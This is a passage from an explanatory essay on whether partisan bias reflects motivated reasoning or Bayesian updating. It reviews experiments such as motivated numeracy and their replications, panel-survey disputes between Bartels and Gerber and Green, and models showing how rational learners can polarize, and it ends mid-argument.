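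|---|---|---|
| No claim about climate views | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "Accepters score higher" | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| "Rejecters score higher" | 2.6 | 3.1 |

People on the left and right were about equally biased. They also did about equally well on the test, contrary to the view that conservatives are less reflective.

The evidence that reflection increases bias came from only one of the two claims. When participants heard that people who reject climate change score higher, liberals and conservatives who had solved no problems were about equally likely to call the test valid. Among those who had solved two, the partisan gap was 28 percentage points larger (plus or minus 19). When participants heard the opposite claim, the gap was large at every level of reflection and grew by only 8 points, which was within the margin of error.

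Kahan suggests that the less reflective participants misread the unfamiliar claim that climate skeptics are the open-minded ones, because his wording was dense. He may be right, but this explanation weakens the result. If these participants failed to react because they misunderstood the claim, the experiment shows only that people must understand a threat to their group before they can respond to it, not that reflective people use their ability to argue a threat away.

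### The skin cream and the gun ban

The motivated numeracy experiment tests that idea more closely, because its problem has a right answer that takes some skill to find. Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then one problem. Some participants saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
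|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages, and had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. Patients did better without the cream, but seeing this requires comparing the recovery rates of the two groups. The raw counts are misleading because many more people used the cream than did not. The largest count, the 223 users who got better, is about three times the 75 users who got worse and twice the 107 non-users who got better, and either comparison suggests that the cream works.

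Other participants saw the same four numbers with different labels. The rows were now cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose over the following year. Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so the table counts against the ban. Kahan and colleagues also made a version with the column headings swapped. Crime then fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of the others, so the table favors the ban. In both versions, a quick look at the biggest number gives the wrong answer. (There was a swapped version of the skin cream problem too.)

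Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, more numerate participants did better regardless of their politics, and 75% of those in the top tenth for numeracy were right. In the gun-ban version, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and the answers depended on party. Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more often partisans found the correct answer when it suited their side than when it did not. The difference was 25 percentage points for people of low numeracy and 45 for people of high numeracy.

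They attribute this to people checking a result more carefully when they dislike it. If a liberal who is good with numbers sees a table in which the ban appears at first glance to raise crime, she dislikes that conclusion, looks again, and discovers that the table supports the ban. If the table wrongly appears at first glance to show that the ban works, she is satisfied, stops there, and gets the problem wrong. A liberal who is bad with numbers has the same motive to look again in the first case, but is less likely to find the mistake.

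The result is ingenious but uncertain. The estimated effect of numeracy on the gap was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. The result could also arise without any wish to protect one's group. Someone who sincerely expects a gun ban to reduce crime has reason to double-check a table that appears to show otherwise, and numerate people benefit more from double-checking.

### Checking the result

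Persson and colleagues, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), repeated the experiment with a large sample and an analysis specified in advance. They did not reproduce the finding that more numerate people are more biased. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western Europe* (2019), had obtained a similar result when they gave 746 Western Europeans tables about immigration. Participants again did worse when the data went against their ideology, but the more numerate were no more polarized.

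Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for the effect in a large sample drawn at random from the US population and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

Ballarini and Sloman's earlier failure to replicate is harder to interpret. They were mainly testing a way to reduce bias, and *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, discusses whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication.

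Research on cognitive reflection has not supported the claim either. Perez Santangelo and Solovey examined how reflection relates to belief in political statements, and their abstract originally reported a slight negative association between reflection and partisan bias. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2024), in *Author Correction*, changed the sign, so more reflective people now appear slightly more biased. The corrected estimate is 0.016, but the 95% interval, from −0.006 to 0.037, includes zero, so the data do not establish a direction. By contrast, whether a statement fit a person's politics had an estimated effect of 0.663 on whether they believed it, which is clearly different from zero.

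### Comparing reflective people with a Bayesian

These experiments mostly test how people interpret or rate information. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out that people's judgments of information can differ from how much it changes their minds. They describe a study in which Ziva Kunda showed women research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. Heavy coffee drinkers were the most critical of the research, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

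Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs directly. In their first study, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. One statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. After each statement they saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that this signal was right two times in three. Later they estimated the probabilities again. A "true" signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who began at 60% (odds of 3:2) should have moved to 75% (odds of 3:1). Participants also took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

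More reflective people came closer to the Bayesian answer. The correlation between test scores and distance from that answer, measured in percentage points, was −0.20 in the first study and −0.18 in a second study of 1,004 people. When distance was measured as a ratio, the correlations were much weaker, at −0.06 and −0.07, and the −0.06 was not significant. When Tappin and colleagues repeated the procedure without showing any signals, reflective people were no closer to the Bayesian answer, so their advantage did not come merely from giving steadier answers.

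In both studies, more reflective people responded significantly more to signals that favored their party, relative to signals that did not, than less reflective people did. But in the first study, the reflective participants were closer to the benchmark for a fair update on both kinds of signal. The less reflective participants had moved too far on uncongenial signals and not far enough on congenial ones. Without the benchmark, the difference between the groups would have looked like support for Kahan.

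Less reflective people may only appear to be biased against their own party. Partisans tend to start out confident in statements that favor their side. Because the scale stops at 100%, a careless second answer has more room to fall than to rise, so carelessness can be mistaken for openness to bad news about their party.

These studies do not quite refute Kahan. In the second, Tappin and colleagues asked participants how accurate the signals were and calculated the benchmark from their answers. Since Kahan locates the bias in the likelihood ratio, this could have hidden some of the bias he describes. The first study avoids that problem by telling participants the accuracy, but a one-word signal gives a clever person little to argue with. Tappin and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their statements concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control, the kind of issue on which Kahan expects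 people to protect their identities.

They also report replicating Kahan's finding on ratings. In the second study, the most reflective participants were the most divided by party when they judged whether individual signals were accurate. So reflective people can disagree more about the quality of information and still update on it at least as fairly as others do. Researchers who measure only the ratings may overestimate how much reasoning ability contributes to polarized beliefs.

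### Ability and bias outside the United States

Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, studied 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. They used participants' opinions on immigration, climate change, inequality and science instead of their party. Participants took a 16-question news quiz in which, for each topic, equal numbers of correct answers favored each side. They also took a 12-item Raven test, a common measure of reasoning ability in which people complete visual patterns.

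People got 40.5% of the uncongenial questions right and did 18 percentage points better on the congenial ones. Each extra correct answer on the Raven test was associated with scoring about one point higher on both kinds of question, so better reasoners knew more, but the gap stayed about the same size. The gap need not come from a motive, because Cefala and colleagues show that their model gives the same results whether people want certain news to be true or start out believing that it is more likely.

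Each step up a five-step scale of education widened the gap by 4.1 points on science but narrowed it by 4.5 on immigration. The researchers suggest that views on science matter more to the identity of educated people, who also held stronger opinions on it. A cold account could also explain the science result. Half of the correct answers to the science questions went against the mainstream expert view, so educated people who usually trust experts would do well on one half and badly on the other, even if they weren't trying to protect their identity.

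Participants then took the quiz again, this time with a report on each question. The reports were right 75% of the time. When a report contradicted their first answer, participants changed it only 31% of the time, and they were 3.6 points more likely to change it if the report suited their opinions. On science, this difference grew by about 1.5 points with each extra correct answer on the Raven test. That is the result most favorable to Kahan, but it comes from one topic and relatively few people, and it just missed significance in an alternative analysis (p = .056). Cefala and colleagues found a stronger effect when they excluded everyone who had updated in the opposite direction, but that evidence is hard to trust because they selected people by the outcome.

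Professional training may protect people from this kind of reasoning better than general ability does. In an experiment that Kahan describes, researchers gave ambiguous legal problems to members of the public, law students, lawyers and judges, and varied the facts to appeal to different political loyalties. The politics of the case swayed the public and the students but not the lawyers and judges. Kahan thinks this protection is limited to a person's own field, so a judge might reason about climate change much as other people do.

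Kahan's central claim, that loyalty to a group influences how people weigh evidence, does not depend on better reasoners being more biased. People made partisan errors in reading the tables in Western Europe as well as in the United States, and the results of the geoengineering experiment are difficult to explain by prior beliefs. But the evidence no longer supports a general rule that better reasoners are more biased, so the greater polarization of sophisticated citizens in surveys needs another explanation. One explanation may be that they follow politics more closely and have heard more of their own side's arguments. Their prior beliefs would then be more divided when they encountered new evidence, even if they weighed it fairly.

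## The case that voters learn as Bayesians, and the dispute over survey panels

A formal model of the cold view treats a voter as someone estimating an unknown quantity from imperfect evidence. The earlier examples of Bayes' rule concerned claims that are either true or false, such as whether unemployment fell, but voters often want to judge matters of degree, such as how well a president manages the economy. A belief about such a quantity has a mean, which is the voter's best guess, and a variance, which measures the voter's uncertainty. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a confident voter's belief has high precision. Evidence also has a precision, which is higher for a thorough investigation than for a rumor.

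If the voter's uncertainty and the errors in the evidence both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), Bayes' rule takes a simple form. The new best guess is an average of the old one and the signal, meaning the value that the new evidence points to, with each weighted by its precision:

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + signal precision × signal) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

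The posterior precision is the sum of the two precisions, so every signal leaves the voter surer than before.

Suppose a Republican rates a Republican president's handling of the economy at +2 and a Democrat rates it at −2, each with a variance of 1. Both then see a signal of 1, also with a variance of 1. Because the variances are equal, each voter moves halfway to the signal. The Republican drops to 1.5, the Democrat rises to −0.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2.

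### Party loyalty as an estimate

Political scientists first used this model to explain party loyalty itself. *The American Voter*, a 1960 study by Angus Campbell and colleagues at the University of Michigan, described party identification as a lasting attachment that affects how people perceive politics. Morris Fiorina argued in 1981 that it was more like a "running tally" of how well the parties had performed. In *Social Psychology, Demographic Variables, and Linear Regression*, Achen (1992) worked out how such a tally would behave if voters were Bayesians.

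In Achen's model, voters use only the information they have and care about the past only as a guide to the future. Each party gives them benefits that fluctuate around a fixed average from one term of office to the next. Party identification is a voter's current estimate of how much better off they are, on average, under one party than under the other. New voters have no experience of their own, so they take a prior from their parents, whose place in society probably resembles their own.

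Suppose the parents' influence is worth two terms of experience. A new voter's first term then gets a third of the weight in their estimate. After eight terms, the parents' share has fallen to a fifth, and the ninth term gets only an eleventh of the weight. The model therefore predicts that parental influence fades and that young voters shift the most when a party does unexpectedly well. Achen lists eleven such predictions and matches them to published findings, including the swing of young voters toward successful incumbents in the 1930s and 1980s. Because he was fitting results that were already known, the matches show only that rational learning could have produced these patterns.

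The assumption of a fixed average has the odd consequence that experienced voters eventually know all they need to know about the parties and almost stop responding to news. Alan Gerber and Donald Green, political scientists at Yale, dropped the assumption in a 1998 article, *Rational Learning and Partisan Attitudes*. They modeled voters who know that parties change, using the Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects.

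The filter adds one step to the normal rule. Before each new signal, the voter increases the variance of their belief, because the truth may have drifted since the last one. Suppose a voter's belief has a variance of 1 and the drift over a term raises it to 2. A signal with a variance of 2 then gets half the weight, and the voter's variance falls back to 1. The same thing happens every term after that, so this voter keeps giving new evidence half the weight, whereas Achen's voter gives it less and less.

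Gerber and Green tested the model on repeated survey interviews with the same people between 1990 and 1992. According to Wikisum's *Gerber and Green*, a set of students' notes on the article, the public's evaluations of the parties changed quickly with new leaders and economic conditions, and age affected how people responded to new information only among those under 30. This fits the Kalman filter better than Achen's model, because the weight Kalman voters give to news falls at first and then levels off.

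### Approval ratings that move together

In their review *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) argued that most studies of partisan bias could not distinguish it from Bayesian learning. Partisans may judge the same president differently because they want different things from a president. If half the students in a dormitory like Mexican food and half don't, mixed reviews on taco day are not evidence of biased perception. A better test for bias is whether both groups notice when a better cook takes over.

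Gerber and Green looked at changes in presidential approval among Democrats, Republicans and Independents, using yearly Gallup figures from 1953 to 1988. Democrats' and Republicans' approval differed greatly in level but rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77 between their yearly changes.

They then checked whether partisans played down bad news about their own side. Their benchmark was Independents, who have no side to protect. In years when the news favored their party, Democrats' approval changed by 1.09 for each unit of change among Independents, and Republicans' by 1.11 (both in log odds). In years when the news was bad for their party, the estimates were lower by 0.13 for Democrats and 0.01 for Republicans, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. If partisans had ignored bad news altogether, the estimates for those years would have been zero.

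This is good evidence that partisans respond to events, but weaker evidence that they respond without bias. With only 29 yearly changes, the margins of error are so wide that partisans could have been discounting bad news by about a third. Yearly averages also hide short-lived resistance, as Gerber and Green acknowledge. Finally, Gallup interviewed different people each time, and a Republican who turns against a Republican president may stop calling himself a Republican, which leaves a more loyal group behind.

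Lebo and Cassino found that unemployment and inflation barely affected approval among the president's own partisans, which is also hard to reconcile with a general rule that partisans of both parties respond equally. Partisans may respond about equally to events overall, including wars and scandals, and still respond unequally to the economy.

### Bartels's argument that unbiased voters should converge

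Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, accepted Bayes' rule as the benchmark but argued that it implies the opposite of what Gerber and Green claimed. In the example of the Republican at +2 and the Democrat at −2, the signal of 1 cut the gap in half, to 2. A signal of 10 would have moved them to 6 and 4, which also leaves a gap of 2. As long as two voters are equally sure of their priors and agree on what the evidence means, the share of the gap that remains is the prior precision divided by the posterior precision, whatever the signal. After years of shared news, Democrats and Republicans should therefore have moved much closer together. If they moved in parallel, something else was offsetting that convergence at about the same rate.

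Bartels tested this with panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. The American National Election Studies interviewed 1,060 people in the fall of 1990, the summer of 1991 and the fall of 1992. Bartels estimated the following equation:

later evaluation = α + λ × earlier evaluation + β × earlier party identification

Here λ is the weight people give to their earlier view, α is the shift that everyone shares, and β is any additional shift that depends on party. Evaluations run from −1 (strong disapproval) to +1 (strong approval), and party identification from −1 (strong Democrats) to +1 (strong Republicans). If everyone drew the same lesson from events, β would be zero.

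Approval of how George H. W. Bush was handling the economy fell sharply between 1991 and 1992. Bartels estimated λ at 0.62, α at −0.54 and β at 0.155, with a standard error of 0.044 for β. Strong Republicans and strong Democrats began 0.84 apart. If both had kept 62% of their earlier view and learned the same thing from events, the gap would have narrowed to 0.52. Party loyalty raised the Republicans' evaluations by 0.155 and lowered the Democrats' by the same amount, which widened the gap by 0.31, to 0.83. When Bartels also removed the effect of party between 1990 and 1991, the final gap was 0.40.

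Bartels ran 92 analyses of this kind, covering opinions of Bush, Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and economic conditions, and 83 of them pointed toward partisan bias. The effects were mostly smaller than in the example, typically between 0.05 and 0.10 on the same scale. For opinions of Bush's performance in 1991–92, the effects were similar among people who knew more about politics and those who knew less.

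Different tastes explain some of these results better than others. They can lead Democrats and Republicans to disagree reasonably about whether a tax policy is good. They are a less plausible explanation for why the two parties' views also diverged over how Carter was handling the Iran hostage crisis and whether each candidate in 1980 was "knowledgeable". Bartels says it would be strange if the parties defined knowledge differently and each candidate happened to fit his own party's definition.

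Bartels also reversed the equation and found that earlier evaluations had almost no effect on later party identification. He took this as evidence that loyalty shapes perceptions far more than they shape loyalty. But one would expect the same result even if party identification were a perfect running tally, because the tally would already include everything the voter had concluded by the earlier interview, and only new experience could change it.

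### Getting the facts wrong

Bartels's most striking evidence comes from a 1988 survey that asked how conditions had changed since 1980, just before Reagan took office. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, and inflation from 13.5% to 4.1%. More than half of strong Democrats said that inflation had gotten worse, compared with 13% of strong Republicans. Fewer than 8% of strong Democrats correctly said that it had gotten much better, while 47% of strong Republicans did. Some people may have confused inflation with high prices, but that does not easily explain why strong Democrats said inflation had gotten worse about four times as often as strong Republicans.

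The pattern reversed under Bill Clinton. In 2000, strong Republicans saw less improvement in the economy since 1992 than strong Democrats did, although most strong Republicans agreed that it had improved.

In 1988, however, Republicans and Democrats agreed that the budget deficit had grown under Reagan and that defense spending had risen. Bartels notes that partisan gaps were small only on subjects where the parties disagreed about policy. This does not explain the deficit very well, since Republicans had an obvious motive to deny that it had grown. Perhaps news about the deficit was too plentiful to miss. *Rational Learners or Impervious Partisans?* (2018) examined whether more economic news reduced partisan bias in five Canadian elections and found that it seemed to do so only in some economic and political conditions.

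The pattern extends beyond the economy. Jerit and Barabas (2012) examined a wide range of political topics over two decades and found that partisans knew more of the facts that confirmed their worldview.

These results rule out different tastes as a general explanation, because whether unemployment rose or fell does not depend on what anyone wants from a president. They do not show how the errors arose. A single survey in 1988 cannot show what respondents believed in 1980 or what they heard in between, and the questions about unemployment and inflation came right after a series about respondents' feelings toward Reagan. Gerber and Green had also suggested that a Democrat who tells an interviewer the economy is bad may not believe it enough to spend less.

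### Bullock's reply that Bayesians can drift apart

Bartels's argument depends on voters being equally sure of their beliefs. In *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion*, John Bullock (2009) showed that without this condition, Bayesians who see the same evidence can end up further apart.

Suppose one voter rates a president at 0 and is very sure (a variance of 0.1), while another rates the president at 1 and is much less sure (a variance of 1). Both see a signal of 5 with a variance of 1. The confident voter's prior is ten times as precise as the signal, so that voter moves only to about 0.45. The unsure voter weights the prior and the signal equally and moves to 3. Both have moved toward the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires, but the gap between them has grown from 1 to about 2.5.

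If the truth does not change and the two voters keep receiving signals, they will eventually agree, but it could take a long time. If every signal is 5, the gap between their beliefs grows until the third signal and does not return to 1 until the thirty-fifth. With one signal a year, a two-year panel survey would record only the divergence.

Changes in a party's performance can prevent voters from reaching lasting agreement, because each change can open a new gap before the old one has closed. Suppose two voters both rate a party at 0, but one thinks parties change slowly and gives each new signal a tenth of the weight, while the other thinks they change quickly and gives it half. After two signals of 4, the first voter is at 0.76 and the second is at 3. If the next signal is −4, they move to about 0.28 and −0.5. The second voter now rates the party lower than the first does, after rating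 it higher, though neither wanted to reach a particular conclusion.

In all these cases, the voters move in the same direction. Bayesians who agree on what the evidence means cannot polarize over a single issue, but *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2025) shows that when they are learning about two or more issues, they can polarize on all of them at once.

In Danenberg's example, two voters want to know whether liberal or conservative policies are better on the economy and on immigration. The left-leaning voter gives a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies being better on both, 1/8 to conservative policies being better on both, and 1/4 to each of the mixed combinations. That is a 62.5% chance of the liberal answer on each issue. The right-leaning voter's beliefs are the mirror image. Both then learn that whichever side is right about one issue is right about the other. This rules out the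 mixed combinations without favoring either side, yet each voter's confidence in their own side's answer rises from 62.5% to 75% on both issues.

More evidence of this kind would not bring them into agreement, because it cannot distinguish between the two remaining possibilities. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* likewise concludes that ideally rational people can polarize even when they share an endless supply of evidence.

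### What a panel can and cannot show

Bullock's point is mathematically correct, so a gap that fails to shrink does not prove bias. But unequal certainty can explain a partisan pattern only if certainty differs between the parties, which gives us a prediction to compare with Bartels's estimates.

If Republicans were surer of their opinion of Bush than Democrats were, Democrats would move further than Republicans in response to the same news, making β positive when the news about him was bad and negative when it was good. If partisans on both sides were resisting unwelcome news, β would be positive in both cases. Bush's ratings rose from 1990 to 1991, around the time of the Gulf War, and fell from 1991 to 1992.

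| Approval of Bush | Shared shift (α), 1990–91 | Effect of party (β), 1990–91 | Shared shift (α), 1991–92 | Effect of party (β), 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.30 | −0.04 | −0.55 | 0.19 |
| Economy | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.54 | 0.16 |
| Foreign policy | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gulf War | 0.53 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.13 |

The results are mixed. On the economy, the effect of party was positive in both periods, which fits bias and not unequal certainty. On overall approval and foreign policy, the effect was close to zero when the news was good and clearly positive when the news was bad, so unequal certainty could be part of the explanation. But many Republicans were already near the top of the scale in 1991 and had little room to rise, which would also lower β. Bartels explains some negative estimates among less informed respondents this way.

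Unlike the Gallup series, a panel follows the same people and records their party before the news arrives, so changes in who calls themselves a Republican cannot produce the result. Bartels also adjusted for the imprecision of survey answers. Without that adjustment, party could look influential only because it helps indicate what a respondent actually thought at the earlier interview. The panels are therefore good evidence that people of different parties who start with the same opinion of a president tend to end up with different ones.

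The panel data show much less about why partisans' opinions stayed apart. Sixteen months passed between the last two interviews, and nobody recorded what the respondents read or heard, how sure they were of their opinions, or how far they trusted their sources. Differences in trust alone can keep Bayesians from agreeing. Bartels's equation also gives everyone in an analysis the same λ, although Bullock argues that people may give their priors different weights. And voters know relevant things that their opinion of Bush's economic record in 1991 doesn't capture. Under Achen's model, a voter whom Republican governments have served well for thirty years has reason to interpret an ambiguous recession more kindly than a Democrat would.

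Bartels acknowledges that partisans may rely on different sources or find different facts important, and that "perceptual biases may sometimes be rational." He uses "bias" to mean that prior loyalties influence how people interpret events. Gerber and Green use the word only when people respond differently to a source despite being equally unsure beforehand and considering it equally credible. Bartels's panels provide evidence of bias in his sense, but they cannot test for it in Gerber and Green's sense because the surveys did not measure certainty or credibility. Motivated reasoning is a still narrower claim because it requires a directional motive.

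Without the missing measurements, we also cannot tell how large any departure from Bayes' rule was. Hill (2017) makes the broader criticism in *Learning Together Slowly* that no earlier research on political learning had measured everything that goes into Bayes' rule.

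## Why motivated and unmotivated learners can look the same

Even if researchers measured everything that Hill says goes into Bayes' rule, including how sure each voter was and how much they trusted the source, they might still not know whether anyone had a directional motive. Social scientists call this observational equivalence, which means that two theories predict the same data, so researchers cannot use the data to choose between them.

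If a bathroom scale shows that a dieter has lost 30 pounds overnight, he will conclude that the scale is broken. He would love the reading to be true, but it conflicts with what he has good reason to believe. When a voter reads a study that contradicts her view of gun control and calls it weak, she may be reasoning as the dieter does, or she may be protecting a belief she wants to keep. She would rate the study the same way in either case.

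*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) traces recognition of the problem to at least 1993, when Jonathan Koehler published an article on how prior beliefs influence scientific judgments of evidence. Koehler is one of several researchers who have found a prior attitude effect. According to *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019), his article is one of the few to compare the effect with a formal Bayesian model, and the effect was consistent with the model.

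### A source that may be flipping a coin

Suppose two readers think a source is equally likely to always tell the truth or to answer every question by flipping a coin. The source denies a claim. If the claim is true, only a coin-flipper could deny it, and would do so half the time, so the chance of a denial is 25%. If the claim is false, a truthful source would always deny it and a coin-flipper would deny it half the time, so the chance is 75%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/3 for both readers.

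| | Reader who starts at 90% | Reader who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim after the denial | 75% | 4% |
| Trust in the source before the denial | 50% | 50% |
| Trust in the source after the denial | 17% | 64% |

The first reader expected a truthful source to confirm the claim, so after the denial this reader thinks the source is more likely to be a coin-flipper. The second reader takes the same denial as a sign of honesty. As in the earlier example of a source of unknown quality, both readers update fairly but end up far apart in how much they trust the source, here by 47 points.

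The gap in trust then affects what they learn next. Suppose the source denies an unrelated claim that both readers had thought 50% likely. The first reader, who now suspects a coin-flipper, drops only to 42%, while the second drops to 18%. An experimenter who began the study at this point would find two people with the same prior and the same evidence, one of whom nearly ignored it. The experimenter might well call that motivated reasoning, even though it came only from an honest disagreement about a different claim.

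### The same problem in research on climate change

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, apply this argument to research on climate change opinions. They say that to demonstrate directional motivated reasoning, researchers must show that a person has a directional goal and handles information in a way that serves it. They find little evidence that meets this standard, because most of the data could also come from people who want to be accurate but differ in what they find credible.

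Feldman and colleagues found that people who were more certain that global warming was happening later used conservative media less. They may have been looking for confirmation or choosing the outlets they thought most reliable. Palm and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2014 Democrats came to support more action on climate change and Republicans less, and called this strong evidence for motivated reasoning. But politicians were moving apart in the same way, so each group may have been listening to leaders it trusted.

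Giving everyone the same information does not remove the ambiguity. When Bolsen and Druckman told people about the scientific consensus on climate change, belief in human-caused warming rose among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics. Knowledgeable Republicans did not move. They may have dismissed the message because it was unwelcome, or they may already have had little faith in climate scientists. (Druckman is therefore questioning the interpretation of some of his own results.)

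Random assignment doesn't distinguish motivated from unmotivated learners, at least in the usual designs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard experimental designs often undermine researchers' causal conclusions. A researcher can randomly assign participants to read either that gun control reduces crime or that it increases crime. For a supporter of gun control, the second finding is both more unpleasant and more surprising. If she rates it lower, the experiment shows that the direction of the finding affected her rating, but not whether the unpleasantness or the surprise was responsible.

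Druckman and McGrath think the difference matters for persuasion. People who distrust climate scientists but want to be accurate need evidence or messengers they find credible. If people are defending a conclusion, better evidence may not help until something changes or satisfies their motive. Wanting to be accurate does not guarantee good results either. In one experiment they describe, a video promoting a climate conspiracy moved both liberals and conservatives further from the truth by making them less likely to believe that scientists agree about warming.

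### What people infer about a biased source

The coin-flipping source makes mistakes at random, but in politics people more often worry about sources that lean to one side. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, built a Bayesian model of how a listener should handle such a source. Earlier models tracked only how reliable or honest a source was. Under those models, a listener who had heard a politician defend several of his party's disastrous policies would expect him to be wrong again, and so to criticize a party policy that had succeeded. In reality, we would expect him to praise it because it is his party's.

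In the new model, an unbiased expert reports the truth and an unbiased non-expert answers at random. A biased source supports whatever favors its side. The listener starts with beliefs about how likely the source is to be biased, in which direction, and how expert it is, and revises them together with the belief about the claim.

Suppose a voter thinks a government policy is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial. She hears about it from a commentator who, she thinks, has an 80% chance of being biased toward the opposition and, if unbiased, would be right nine times in ten. If the commentator calls the policy harmful, her confidence that it is harmful rises only from 50% to 54%, because a biased commentator would have said so anyway. If the commentator calls it beneficial, her confidence that it is beneficial rises to 90%, because only an unbiased commentator would say that. If she also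 supports the government, her belief moves 40 percentage points in response to congenial news and only 4 in response to uncongenial news. This asymmetry looks like motivated reasoning, even though she has updated correctly given her beliefs about the commentator.

Young and de-Wit tested the model on British adults, 145 of whom passed all the attention and memory checks. Each read six short dialogues set in an imaginary democracy, in which James tells Anne, who has no opinion on a new government policy, what someone has said about it. That source was either a construction worker or the head of a policy research institute, and supported the government, the opposition or neither consistently. Participants had already estimated how biased and how expert each source was. The researchers entered those estimates into the model, without adjusting it to fit the results, and compared its predictions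 with what participants thought Anne should now believe. Across the 12 combinations of source and message, the average answer was always within 10 percentage points of the prediction. Young and de-Wit report that a preregistered second study also supported the model.

So people can discount biased sources in a roughly Bayesian way. Young and de-Wit chose an invented country to keep participants' own loyalties from interfering, so the model's close fit does not show whether people reason as well about their own party. The model also takes the listener's initial view of the source as given. After the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, Republicans who learned of the endorsement saw the journal as more biased. Both the model and a wish to discredit an opponent can explain that reaction.

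### When shared evidence pushes Bayesians in opposite directions

The readers of the coin-flipping source both moved toward the denial. Attitude polarization, in which two sides move in opposite directions, looks like better evidence of a motive. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, which Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart wrote, gives the exact condition under which Bayesians can do this too. Suppose one person thinks a claim less likely than another person does, or they consider it equally likely, and neither is certain. A shared piece of evidence polarizes them if, and only if, the following holds:

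first person's likelihood ratio < 1 < second person's likelihood ratio

For the same evidence to polarize two people who follow Bayes' rule, the more doubtful person must think it counts against the claim, while the other thinks it counts in favor. In 2014, the psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp used this condition to argue that some published experiments on polarization are compatible with Bayes' rule.

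*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* illustrates the condition with two polling experts and an election. Each of two parties will choose between two candidates in a primary, and the experts give these chances of winning the general election:

| | Party A, candidate 1 | Party A, candidate 2 | Party B, candidate 3 | Party B, candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
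| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Candidates 1 and 3 then win their primaries. The first expert thinks Party A has picked its weaker candidate and Party B its stronger one, and lowers their estimate of Party A's chances from 42% to 33%. The second expert thinks candidate 1 is the strongest of all, and raises their estimate from 58% to 67%. The likelihood ratios are 0.7 and about 1.4, on either side of 1 as the condition requires. The experts interpret the results differently because they already disagreed about how strong the candidates were.

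Two people can even start with the same belief and end far apart. Suppose two voters both think a bill has a 50% chance of working, and a senator says that it will work. One voter is 90% sure that the senator is telling the truth, and the other is 90% sure that the senator is saying the opposite of the truth. The first voter should now think the bill has a 90% chance of working, and the second should think it has a 10% chance. Druckman and McGrath mention a similar case from the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, in which someone overhears a knowledgeable speaker with opposing interests advising other people. It may be sensible for the listener to do the opposite of what the speaker advises.

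People who agree about what the evidence means can also polarize if the question is one of degree. The economists Avinash Dixit and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2007 how the failure of a policy could lead some rational citizens to want it reversed and others to want more of it. Suppose a spending program was too small, too large or about right, and that it had an 80% chance of failing if it was too small or too large and a 20% chance if it was about right. One voter starts with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50% for these three possibilities. After the program fails, they become 64%, 16% and 20%. A voter with the opposite suspicion goes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 16%, 64% and 20%. Both voters now think the size was probably wrong, and each is more convinced of the fault they already suspected. This requires evidence that is likely at both extremes and unlikely in between. Evidence that consists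 of a single number with normally distributed errors, as in Bartels's model, cannot have this effect.

These results show that polarization does not prove motivated reasoning, but they don't show that real polarization comes from Bayesian updating. As Tappin and Gadsby acknowledge, a Bayesian model can explain almost any data if the researcher is free to choose the priors and likelihood ratios after seeing the data. They conclude that much of the evidence on how people rate information neither supports nor undermines the Bayesian view. They propose measuring people's confidence in their beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves, which would give researchers less freedom to make the model fit any result.

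### A wish that works like earlier evidence

The discussion so far has shown how unmotivated learners can look motivated. In *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025), Andrew Little, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shows that a person with a motive can also update exactly as an unmotivated Bayesian would. The reason is easy to see from a formula for motivated beliefs in Little's *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (2022).

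Little assumes that people trade off two goals, staying close to what the evidence supports and believing what they like. The best compromise multiplies the probability of each possibility by a number that increases with how pleasant it is to believe. For a claim that is either true or false, this gives:

odds the person holds = odds the evidence supports × wish factor

A wish factor of 1 means that the person doesn't care about the answer, and a factor of 4 means that the wish quadruples the odds. When new evidence arrives, the person multiplies by its likelihood ratio as usual:

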